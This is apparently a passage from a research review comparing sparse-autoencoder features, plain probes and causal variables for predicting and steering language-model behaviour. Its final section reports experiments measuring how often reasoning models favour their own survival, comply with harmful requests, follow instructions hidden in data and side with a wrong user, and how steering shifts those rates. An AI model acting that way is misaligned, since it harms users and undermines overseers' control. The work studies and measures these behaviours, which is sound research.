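| Llama 3.1 8B (15) | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (23) | −0.22 | −0.22 |
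| Qwen3 8B (18) | 0.28 | about 0.01 |

The middle column is more relevant to a forecast than the right-hand column, which Khan and colleagues emphasise, because nobody knows in advance which features will reach the target. The middle column shows a clearly weaker relationship in layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model. The correlation also fades in the deepest layers. In Qwen3, the features that never reached the target tended to be the more crowded ones, the opposite of what the idea predicts.

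Crowding can be used to rank features, but not to choose a steering strength. A regression on crowding and two similar measures predicted the required strength hardly better than guessing the average, partly because the strength scale was coarse. In layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, with the smaller SAE, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, which left little variation to predict.

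The forecast also depends partly on intervention. Khan and colleagues first discarded features that barely changed the model's output when forced to a fixed value, so crowding sorts only features already shown to have some effect. Crowding still predicted the strength needed better than a small trial did. With the larger SAE, among the features that reached the target, crowding had a correlation of −0.44 with the strength eventually needed, compared with −0.34 for the change in refusals at a strength of 1.

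A feature that is easy to steer may still cause side effects when steered. Duan found that crowded features caused more side effects in GPT-2 and were less stable in Pythia. Both results make sense if steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which would lower the strength needed and spread the effect. Khan and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't measure side effects.

### Choosing features by their activity

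Many steering methods use a simpler forecast. They score each feature by how much its activity differs between texts with and without the desired behavior, then steer with the k highest-scoring features. This assumes that the features that best track a behavior are also the best at producing it.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four such scores on three tasks, including making text more positive and less toxic. Steering success rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the 50 highest-scoring features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. A few might do so by luck, but this should happen less often if the ranking closely tracked steering ability.

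Liu, Wang and Zou suspect that SAEs split a concept into several similar features, only some of which get high scores. They therefore keep the highest-scoring features and add those with the most similar decoder directions. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, this raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in reducing toxicity with Llama when features were scored by the difference in mean activity. With the same scoring method, the gain on that task was only 0.02 points for Gemma.

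A feature's decoder neighbours don't always have similar labels. One of the top features for reducing toxicity in Gemma was labelled as discussions of values in relationships, yet it had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with a neighbour whose label was about programming errors. A feature for strong anger and one for profanity, which seem much closer in meaning, had a similarity of only 0.20. If decoder neighbours often differ in meaning, crowding could make a feature easier to steer for one behavior and useless or harmful for another.

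### Following the effect through later layers

Similarity between directions is also limited as a predictor because it is symmetric, but the effects of steering need not be. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behavior changed 66 others in three models. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

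Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how later layers change a steering direction. They used unsteered text to learn a map from activations in the layer where they steer to activations a few layers later. They then passed each steering direction through the map and used a probe for every other behavior to predict whether that behavior would increase or decrease. For side effects the method flagged as important, this prediction was correct in 68 to 78% of cases. They used only steering vectors. The same map could be applied to an SAE feature's decoder direction, but someone would still need a probe for each behavior they wanted to check.

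## Do sparse autoencoder features predict better than plain probes?

To find out whether a text is about Italy, a researcher can fit a probe to the model's raw activations, or run the activations through an SAE first and fit a probe to a few of its features. If the features match real concepts, the SAE probe should need fewer training examples. An activation in Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 numbers, so a plain probe has 3,584 weights to fit, and with fewer than 3,584 training examples it can usually fit even random answers perfectly. A probe on 16 features has only 16 weights, so it is less able to learn accidental patterns and should also transfer better to new kinds of text.

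Choosing the 16 features can still let in accidental patterns. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 features, each equally likely to be on or off for any example. About 128 of them would match the answers on ten training examples by chance (131,072 / 2¹⁰). Real features are mostly off, so fewer would match, but the advantage of using few features isn't guaranteed.

Most studies of this question test how well features and probes predict a property of the input text, such as its topic, rather than a property of the model's output. The results are still indirect evidence about how well features predict behavior, because a feature that fails to detect something in the prompt is unlikely to predict behavior that depends on it.

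### 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they kept the k features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples,

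|mean fᵢ(yes) − mean fᵢ(no)|

and fitted a linear probe to those, with k = 16 or 128. The competition was five methods that used raw activations: a plain linear probe, a linear probe on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

To avoid rewarding lucky test scores, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each dataset on validation data, which they had set aside for this purpose, and only then scored it on the test data. They did this once with the five raw methods and once with SAE probes added:

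gain = test AUC (SAE probes allowed) − test AUC (raw methods only)

This measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. It doesn't work when the validation data don't represent the test data well, so for wrong answers and shifted inputs they compared one SAE probe directly with a plain probe.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss on average |
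| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training answers flipped | Worse than the plain probe on average |
| Shifted inputs | Test texts altered, in 8 tasks | Often worse than the plain probe |

The selection method could hurt the SAE probes. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of an SAE probe, even if it then did badly on the test. But the best SAE probe also did worse on average than the best raw method when the researchers compared the two directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, they repeated every condition except shifted inputs, and SAE probes again brought no gain.

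### Accurate features with misleading labels

One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlors, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, a difference its label did not indicate.

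They also tested whether labels could show which features would transfer. A language model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels seemed to the task. Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC on French by 0.024. The lowest-ranked feature, labeled as being about laboratory equipment, did slightly better on French than the living-room feature (0.648 against 0.640). The rank correlation between relevance and AUC on French is 0.17 for all eight features and 0.75 without the laboratory feature. The labels were therefore somewhat useful for predicting transfer, but not for finding the best feature.

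Other features predicted well even though their labels had nothing to do with the task:

| Task | Label of the best feature | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Is this place in Italy? | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| Is this headline from Obama's presidency? | Strings of numbers, often mathematical | 0.782 |
| Is this news story on a given topic? (three tasks) | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988 to 0.991 |

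The Italy feature does respond to Italian things, so its label is wrong. The feature for news topics also identified short texts perfectly in another task. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it tracks text length, which happened to differ between topics. It would probably fail on news stories of equal length, and neither its label nor its AUC shows this.

### Advantages that disappeared

Some early results favoured SAEs, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) describes how these advantages disappeared one by one as Kantamneni and Engels improved the baselines. For instance, SAE probes had the best test scores on some datasets with many wrong answers. But the researchers could not reliably identify those datasets in advance from validation scores, so the wins were probably luck.

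A plain probe also pointed to a flaw in a dataset, though finding such flaws had seemed to be another advantage of sparse autoencoder features. One feature distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. When the researchers ran the plain probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it too was most active on punctuation.

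The largest reversal came from using more than the last token. When they took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat the plain last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the plain probes still saw only one token. The researchers therefore built a plain probe that could also use the whole text:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = softmax(xₜ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe reads from its activation. With this baseline included, the share of the 60 datasets on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%, or about five datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may also explain the slight advantage for SAE probes that Anthropic researchers reported in 2024.

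Sparse autoencoder features kept one advantage over plain probes when the training labels were flawed. In a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, three language models together disagreed with 25% of the labels. A probe using a single feature, one active on ungrammatical text, was right about these disputed sentences more often than a plain probe trained on the flawed labels. A probe with only one input has little capacity to learn the errors in its training data. But the two probes were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single-feature probe must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones.

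### Harmful requests of a new kind

Kantamneni and colleagues used only eight tasks with shifted inputs. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one such task in depth, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources. Many test prompts used disguises absent from training, and some only looked harmful. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model complied, so the probes had to detect the user's intent rather than the model's refusal.

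A plain probe transferred better than a few SAE features, the opposite of what they expected. The plain probe was almost perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single feature from the original SAE couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fitted those and did nearly as well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new kinds. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

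Smith and colleagues also fitted probes to the SAE's reconstruction x̂, which combines all its active features. They report these probes' losses relative to the plain probe, from which the scores can be calculated.

| Input to the probe | AUC, training prompts | AUC, similar prompts | AUC, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
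| Reconstruction, fine-tuned SAE | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.960 |

The SAE probe's score of 0.951 means it misranks about one pair of prompts in 20, while the plain probe misranks about one in 1,000. Using too few features can't explain this gap. The SAE seems to discard information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but matters on new ones, so a test on familiar prompts would not have revealed the problem.

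The SAE helped the plain probe somewhat. One of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes. Otherwise, the plain probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut and transferred less well.

The team suggests several reasons why the SAE probes transferred poorly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones, in which case using only a few features wouldn't protect a probe from relying on them. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. These findings, along with negative results from other groups, led the team to give SAE research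 a lower priority.

### Do the usual scores track practical ones?

Developers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations, and often by their label scores. *SAEBench* adds more practical tests and runs them all on over 200 SAEs of seven designs.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
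| Label score | Whether a language model can tell from the label when a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features predict a known property |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature stays off when a more specific one is on |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous knowledge and spares the rest |
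| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablation stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the features for one class harms only the probe for that class |

SAE designs often ranked differently on different measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in a nested dictionary, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and label scores generally improved in every design. But absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most other designs. A researcher who chose an SAE by its label score would therefore tend to pick a large dictionary, even where a smaller one separates concepts better.

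Some of this disagreement may come from faults in the practical tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to measure how closely each SAE matched them. With 10 features ablated, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with this match. The correlation for SCR was 0.65, but a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. With 500 features ablated, the SCR correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. *SAEBench* bases its main SCR and TPP results on 20 features, so those results deserve little weight. The Matryoshka results on RAVEL and absorption don't depend on either test.

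The most reliable practical measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. The measures that could tell SAEs apart at all had an average rank correlation with one another of 0.44 among very different SAEs and 0.08 among similar ones. A small improvement in reconstruction or label score therefore gives almost no reason to expect better predictions. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no statistically significant improvement in probing across eight SAE designs released between 2023 and the end of 2024.

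### Where SAE features did better

In *SAEBench*, probes on single SAE features clearly beat probes on single raw channels, which were 65% accurate. This shows that a single SAE feature holds more information about a concept than a single raw channel. But a raw channel is only one number in the activation, and a plain probe combines all of them, so the result doesn't show that SAEs predict better than plain probes.

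*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence. The researchers added up each feature's activity over all the tokens of a text, turned each total into a yes or no, and fitted a probe to the whole dictionary. These probes detected toxic text in several languages with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on raw activations. But the raw probes used only the last token, the same kind of mismatch that had inflated the SAE results of Kantamneni and colleagues. The SAE probes also used tens of thousands of features, so they don't test whether a few features are enough. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the yes-or-no step in their own whole-text tests, it made the SAE probes worse.

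The transfer results are mixed as well. Probes trained on English toxicity data scored 15 to 20% lower on other languages than probes trained on those languages. They still did better than chance, so some features must work across languages, unlike the one for "living room". The full dictionary gave the highest scores in individual cases, but a selection of 10 to 50 features had a higher average.

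Gallifant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder features to predict whether Gemma 2 9B would answer factual questions correctly. With the right background text in the prompt, the features achieved an F1 above 0.80, generally better than raw last-token activations. With misleading text, F1 dropped by about 20%. Features from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own features. The researchers see this as a promising way to monitor strong models with weak ones. This result also suggests that much of the prediction depends on how hard the question is, which a predictor might learn without looking inside either model.

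*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that in medical search, sparse features lost less accuracy outside the training domain than large dense representations did. But a small dense representation often did about as well, so the benefit may come from limited capacity rather than the features' meaning.

### Was it a fair test?

Even a perfect SAE might not win these comparisons. Suppose a property depends equally on 100 independent features, and a probe may use only 16. The correlation between what it reads and the full sum is

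√(16/100) = 0.4

If both sums follow a bell curve, the probe gets a yes-or-no answer right only about 63% of the time. A plain probe can read the full sum as one direction. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein model, shows how much the limit can matter. For one type of protein structure, a plain probe had an F1 of 0.82, while the best single feature had 0.51. Across such structures, a probe on all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the plain probe's score.

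A reader of the post by Kantamneni and Engels objected that their tests used a single layer for every task, chosen because the raw methods did best there on average. A concept might be spread over many features at that layer even if a single feature captures it at another. This would hurt plain probes less, since they can combine many weak signals. Someone replied that the choice does favour plain probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true concepts might offer "only a mild" advantage for probing.

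Sam Marks of Anthropic objected more broadly that the DeepMind study tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. He thinks it would be fairer to let people use the features' labels to decide which ones a probe may rely on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a gap this large meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

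These objections explain why SAE probes might not outperform plain probes, but they are weaker explanations of what the SAEs lost. A limit on the number of features can't account for the drop from 0.999 to 0.951 with the full reconstruction, and the choice of layer doesn't explain why a feature for living rooms isn't useful in French.

Plain probes have weaknesses too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained them on simulated data in which some concepts appeared together, then tested them on a new combination of those concepts. The probes failed when there were more concepts than dimensions, because the concepts' directions then overlap and a probe learns to correct only for the overlaps in its training data. SAEs also failed, so the paper considers other forms of sparse coding.

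Plain probes also need examples of what they are meant to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) covers the case where a researcher has only safe text and wants to flag anything that departs from it. Using SAE features instead of raw activations raised one such detector's average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 in models with at least 8 billion parameters. This gain is larger than any from SAE features in the comparisons with labelled examples, but many plain probes trained on such examples score well above 0.806 on their own tasks.

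## Must a feature be causal to predict behavior?

A probe can predict a model's behavior from activations the model doesn't use, as long as they vary with that behavior. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1. The model refuses a request when x₁ is 1 and doesn't use x₂, but the two numbers always match in the researcher's examples. A probe that reads x₁, a probe that reads x₂ and a probe that weights them equally will all predict refusals perfectly on those examples, even though ablating x₂ would not change any of the model's replies.

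No test on the original examples can distinguish the three probes, which differ only on prompts where x₂ is unrelated to x₁. On those prompts, the probe on x₁ keeps its AUC of 1, and the probe on x₂ falls to 0.5. The equal-weight probe gives a refused prompt and an accepted one the same score a quarter of the time. Each tie counts as half correct, so the probe's AUC is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

Researchers who studied what language models know about grammar ran into this problem well before sparse autoencoders were common.

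### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with enough capacity can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

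| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network predicts real tags as well as the linear probe does, but it could have learned meaningless tags nearly as well. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

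*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for not resembling real language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag. A lookup table with no trained weights does as well on the task as any method can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. But even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it extracts.

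### Information the model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could find a property that was useless for a network's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. They trained a comparison network on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense.

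For one network design, the probe was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless and 82.9% when it had not, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment was repeated with four designs and with two other properties: whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was. Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design, but it still differed little depending on whether the task required tense. In an artificial task, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained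 less information about it, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

These networks learned a single task, whereas a large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property of a prompt will help it with some prediction. Calling a property "unused" can then only mean that the model doesn't use it for the behavior in question.

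### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the rest of the sentence, uses a given property to make its predictions. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe to detect it in the activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until one did no better than always guessing the most common class. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

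BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion. The two right-hand columns give its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions deleted | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
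| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes easily detect phrase boundaries, yet BERT performed very slightly better when that information was deleted. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than deleting random directions did. The row for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because the procedure deleted 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions was almost as harmful.

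Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation close to zero between probe accuracy and a property's importance, but with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since they were clearly readable at a point where BERT didn't need them.

Such a conclusion applies only to the task and layer tested. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting the feature that marks the end of a phrase lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT therefore seems to use the feature a little when it can't see the word. It may also have used the feature in earlier layers.

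### Finding a causal variable

If a researcher knows which part of an activation the model uses, does that part predict behavior better? Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer a question correctly. One of their tasks, PriceTag, uses prompts like this:

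"Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7."

Earlier research found that language models use two checks to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. The lower check tests whether the price is above the lower bound, the upper check tests whether it is below the upper bound, and the model answers "yes" if both pass. Each check is a causal variable, an intermediate result that helps determine the answer.

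To find where Llama stores a check, Huang and colleagues used a learned interchange intervention, which copies from one prompt to another only the part of the activation that lies along a few directions, the rows of a matrix Q:

r(new) = (I − QᵀQ) r(base) + QᵀQ r(source)

Here r is the activation at a given layer and token. The left-hand term keeps the part of the base prompt's activation outside the chosen directions, and the right-hand term supplies the source prompt's values along those directions.

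Training adjusts Q and leaves Llama unchanged. Suppose the base prompt asks whether a $9 item costs between $2 and $6. The upper check fails, so the answer is "no". The source prompt is the $7 example, where the upper check passes. Copying the source's upper check into the base run should change the answer to "yes". Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 such pairs so that the swapped runs would give the expected answers. They used only prompts that Llama had answered correctly. They located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, at the tokens for the whole-dollar part of the item's price.

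### From a variable to a forecast

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether an answer came from the known mechanism. Suppose a new prompt uses a different currency and asks whether a £12 item costs between £5 and £10, and Llama wrongly answers "yes". If Llama used the two checks, both must have passed. The researcher copies the upper check from this run into the run on the $9 item, where only the upper check had failed. If it passed in the new run, the answer for the $9 item should change to "yes". If that answer stays "no", the "yes" for the £12 item probably didn't come from the two checks, and it deserves less trust. The researcher repeats the swap with many base prompts, so that no single one decides the result:

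score = swaps that give the expected answer / all swaps

In this form the method can miss an error within the mechanism. If Llama had compared 12 with 10 wrongly, so that its upper check actually passed, every swap would give the expected answer and the wrong "yes" would get a high score. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the prompt instead of Llama's answer. This would catch such errors, but anyone who can work out both checks from the prompt already knows the right answer.

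Their other method, value probing, needs no swaps once Q is known. They fit a linear classifier that reads the variable's value from the located directions, using familiar prompts that Llama answered correctly. The score is the probability of the likeliest value:

score = max p(value)

If the classifier gives a 98% probability that the upper check passed, Llama probably computed the check in the usual way. A probability of only 55% may mean that something went wrong.

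### Familiar and shifted inputs

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones, confidence scores and correctness probes, on five tasks. A confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. A correctness probe is a linear probe trained to predict whether the answer is right, usually from activations at the last token of the prompt. They also trained correctness probes on activations at the causal variable's location.

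Besides PriceTag, the tasks were picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming a city's country (from the RAVEL data), answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. For each task, they made two kinds of shifted inputs, which changed the wording or format but not what the model had to do. They picked changes that clearly lowered its accuracy. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

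The table gives AUCs on familiar inputs and on seven of the ten shifts. For confidence, each row shows the best of four versions.

| Inputs | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| – other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
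| – Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| – Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| – examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| – distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
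| – longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| – reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar PriceTag prompts, the ordinary probe at the last token predicted errors better than counterfactual simulation. Changing the currency sign cut the probe's AUC from 0.955 to 0.627, while simulation's fell only to 0.856. Simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report that its average advantage over earlier methods was 13.84%.

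This comparison changes the method as well as the location. The two correctness probes differ only in location, so comparing them isolates its effect. For exam questions and Harry Potter, they are practically the same probe, because the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt. In the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable did better on all six shifts, by 0.02 to 0.22 (0.11 on average).

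Training a probe on the causal variable doesn't guarantee that it will be robust. On PriceTag, such a probe still fell from 0.955 to 0.693, presumably because it had also learned patterns that hold only for the familiar prompts. On the reworded names task, a probe on parts of the activation outside the causal variable had a higher AUC (0.749) than the probe on the variable itself (0.665).

A feature can also be causal and still predict badly. Huang and colleagues found that swapping some variables in early layers changed the model's answer as expected, but these variables hardly predicted whether the answer would be right. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. On PriceTag, for instance, the item's price affects the answer, but a model that reads every price correctly can still compare them incorrectly.

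### What the method costs

Someone first has to know how the model solves the task, which earlier researchers had worked out for PriceTag. For exam questions on subjects from law to algebra, the known mechanism covers only how the model picks an option, and on familiar questions simulation did slightly worse than confidence scores.

The researcher also needs familiar prompts with checked answers. Most of these experiments used about a thousand correct answers. Unlike a correctness probe, simulation and value probing don't need examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. But simulation has to generate an answer again for every base prompt, so using 20 base prompts takes about 20 times as much compute as a confidence score. Huang and colleagues left simulation out of their tests on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required.

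Knowing what the answers look like also helps. The AUC of 0.856 for the other currency comes from a version that searches Llama's reply for "yes" or "no". A version that uses only the probabilities of the first tokens scored 0.624, no better than the ordinary probe.

Counterfactual simulation doesn't strictly measure predictive value, because it needs the model's answer and intervenes on other runs. Value probing comes closer, because it can use the prompt alone. It beat the last-token probe on seven of the ten shifts, though by less than 0.005 on two of them, and lost clearly on both city shifts. So the evidence that causal variables predict better is weaker when the researcher only reads them rather than intervening on them.

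### Behavior that has yet to happen

A feature that detects a behavior in finished text may be little use for forecasting it. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish detection features, which respond to behavior already in the text, from prediction features, which track how likely the behavior is to occur later. They studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

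The model's behavior is often still undetermined when its reasoning starts. Depending on the model and behavior, 23% to 88% of prompts led to the behavior in some but not all of ten responses. For one harmful request, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance, compared with 40% for "Alright, so I need to".

To measure how likely a behavior was at each point in a response, Kortukov and colleagues cut the response after every sentence and had the model finish it 10 or 30 times from each cut. They labeled each sentence with the share of completions that showed the behavior. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activation at the end of the sentence, and tested the probe on new prompts.

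The probe's average error was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for three multiple-choice behaviors, such as preferring an immediate reward, and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for three free-form ones, such as complying with harmful requests. It correctly predicted whether the behavior was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. Some of the error comes from the labels, each of which is the share of ten completions that show the behavior. If the true chance is 50%, that share will be off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecast would appear to have an error of 0.12.

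A detection probe, trained in the same way but only on activations from final answers, did much worse early in the reasoning. The gap shrank towards the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the answers. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent detected and future behavior differently. A simpler possibility is that the detection probe did badly because it wasn't trained on activations from the middle of a chain of thought. Either way, a probe trained only on final answers forecasts behavior poorly.

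### Steering by selection

Kortukov and colleagues also used their forecasts to steer the model. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence, a probe (here a small neural network) predicts how likely the behavior is after each one, and the candidate with the highest or lowest prediction becomes part of the response. The table lists how often an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed each behavior.

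| Behavior | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers immediate reward | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Seeks wealth | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
| Favors its own survival | 22.6% | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Follows instructions hidden in data | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
| Sides with a user who is in the wrong | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

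The effects were often smaller in the other models. In QwQ-32B, for example, following hidden instructions went from 86.0% to 77.7% or 92.7%.

For comparison, the researchers also steered by adding difference-in-means vectors computed from final answers, limiting the strength so that fewer than 10% of responses became unusable. In the DeepSeek model, this was about as effective as selecting sentences, but it made the text less natural (as measured by perplexity) in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for selection. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the vector steered more strongly than selection for three behaviors but ruined almost all the output for the other three. In QwQ-32B, it usually steered more strongly.

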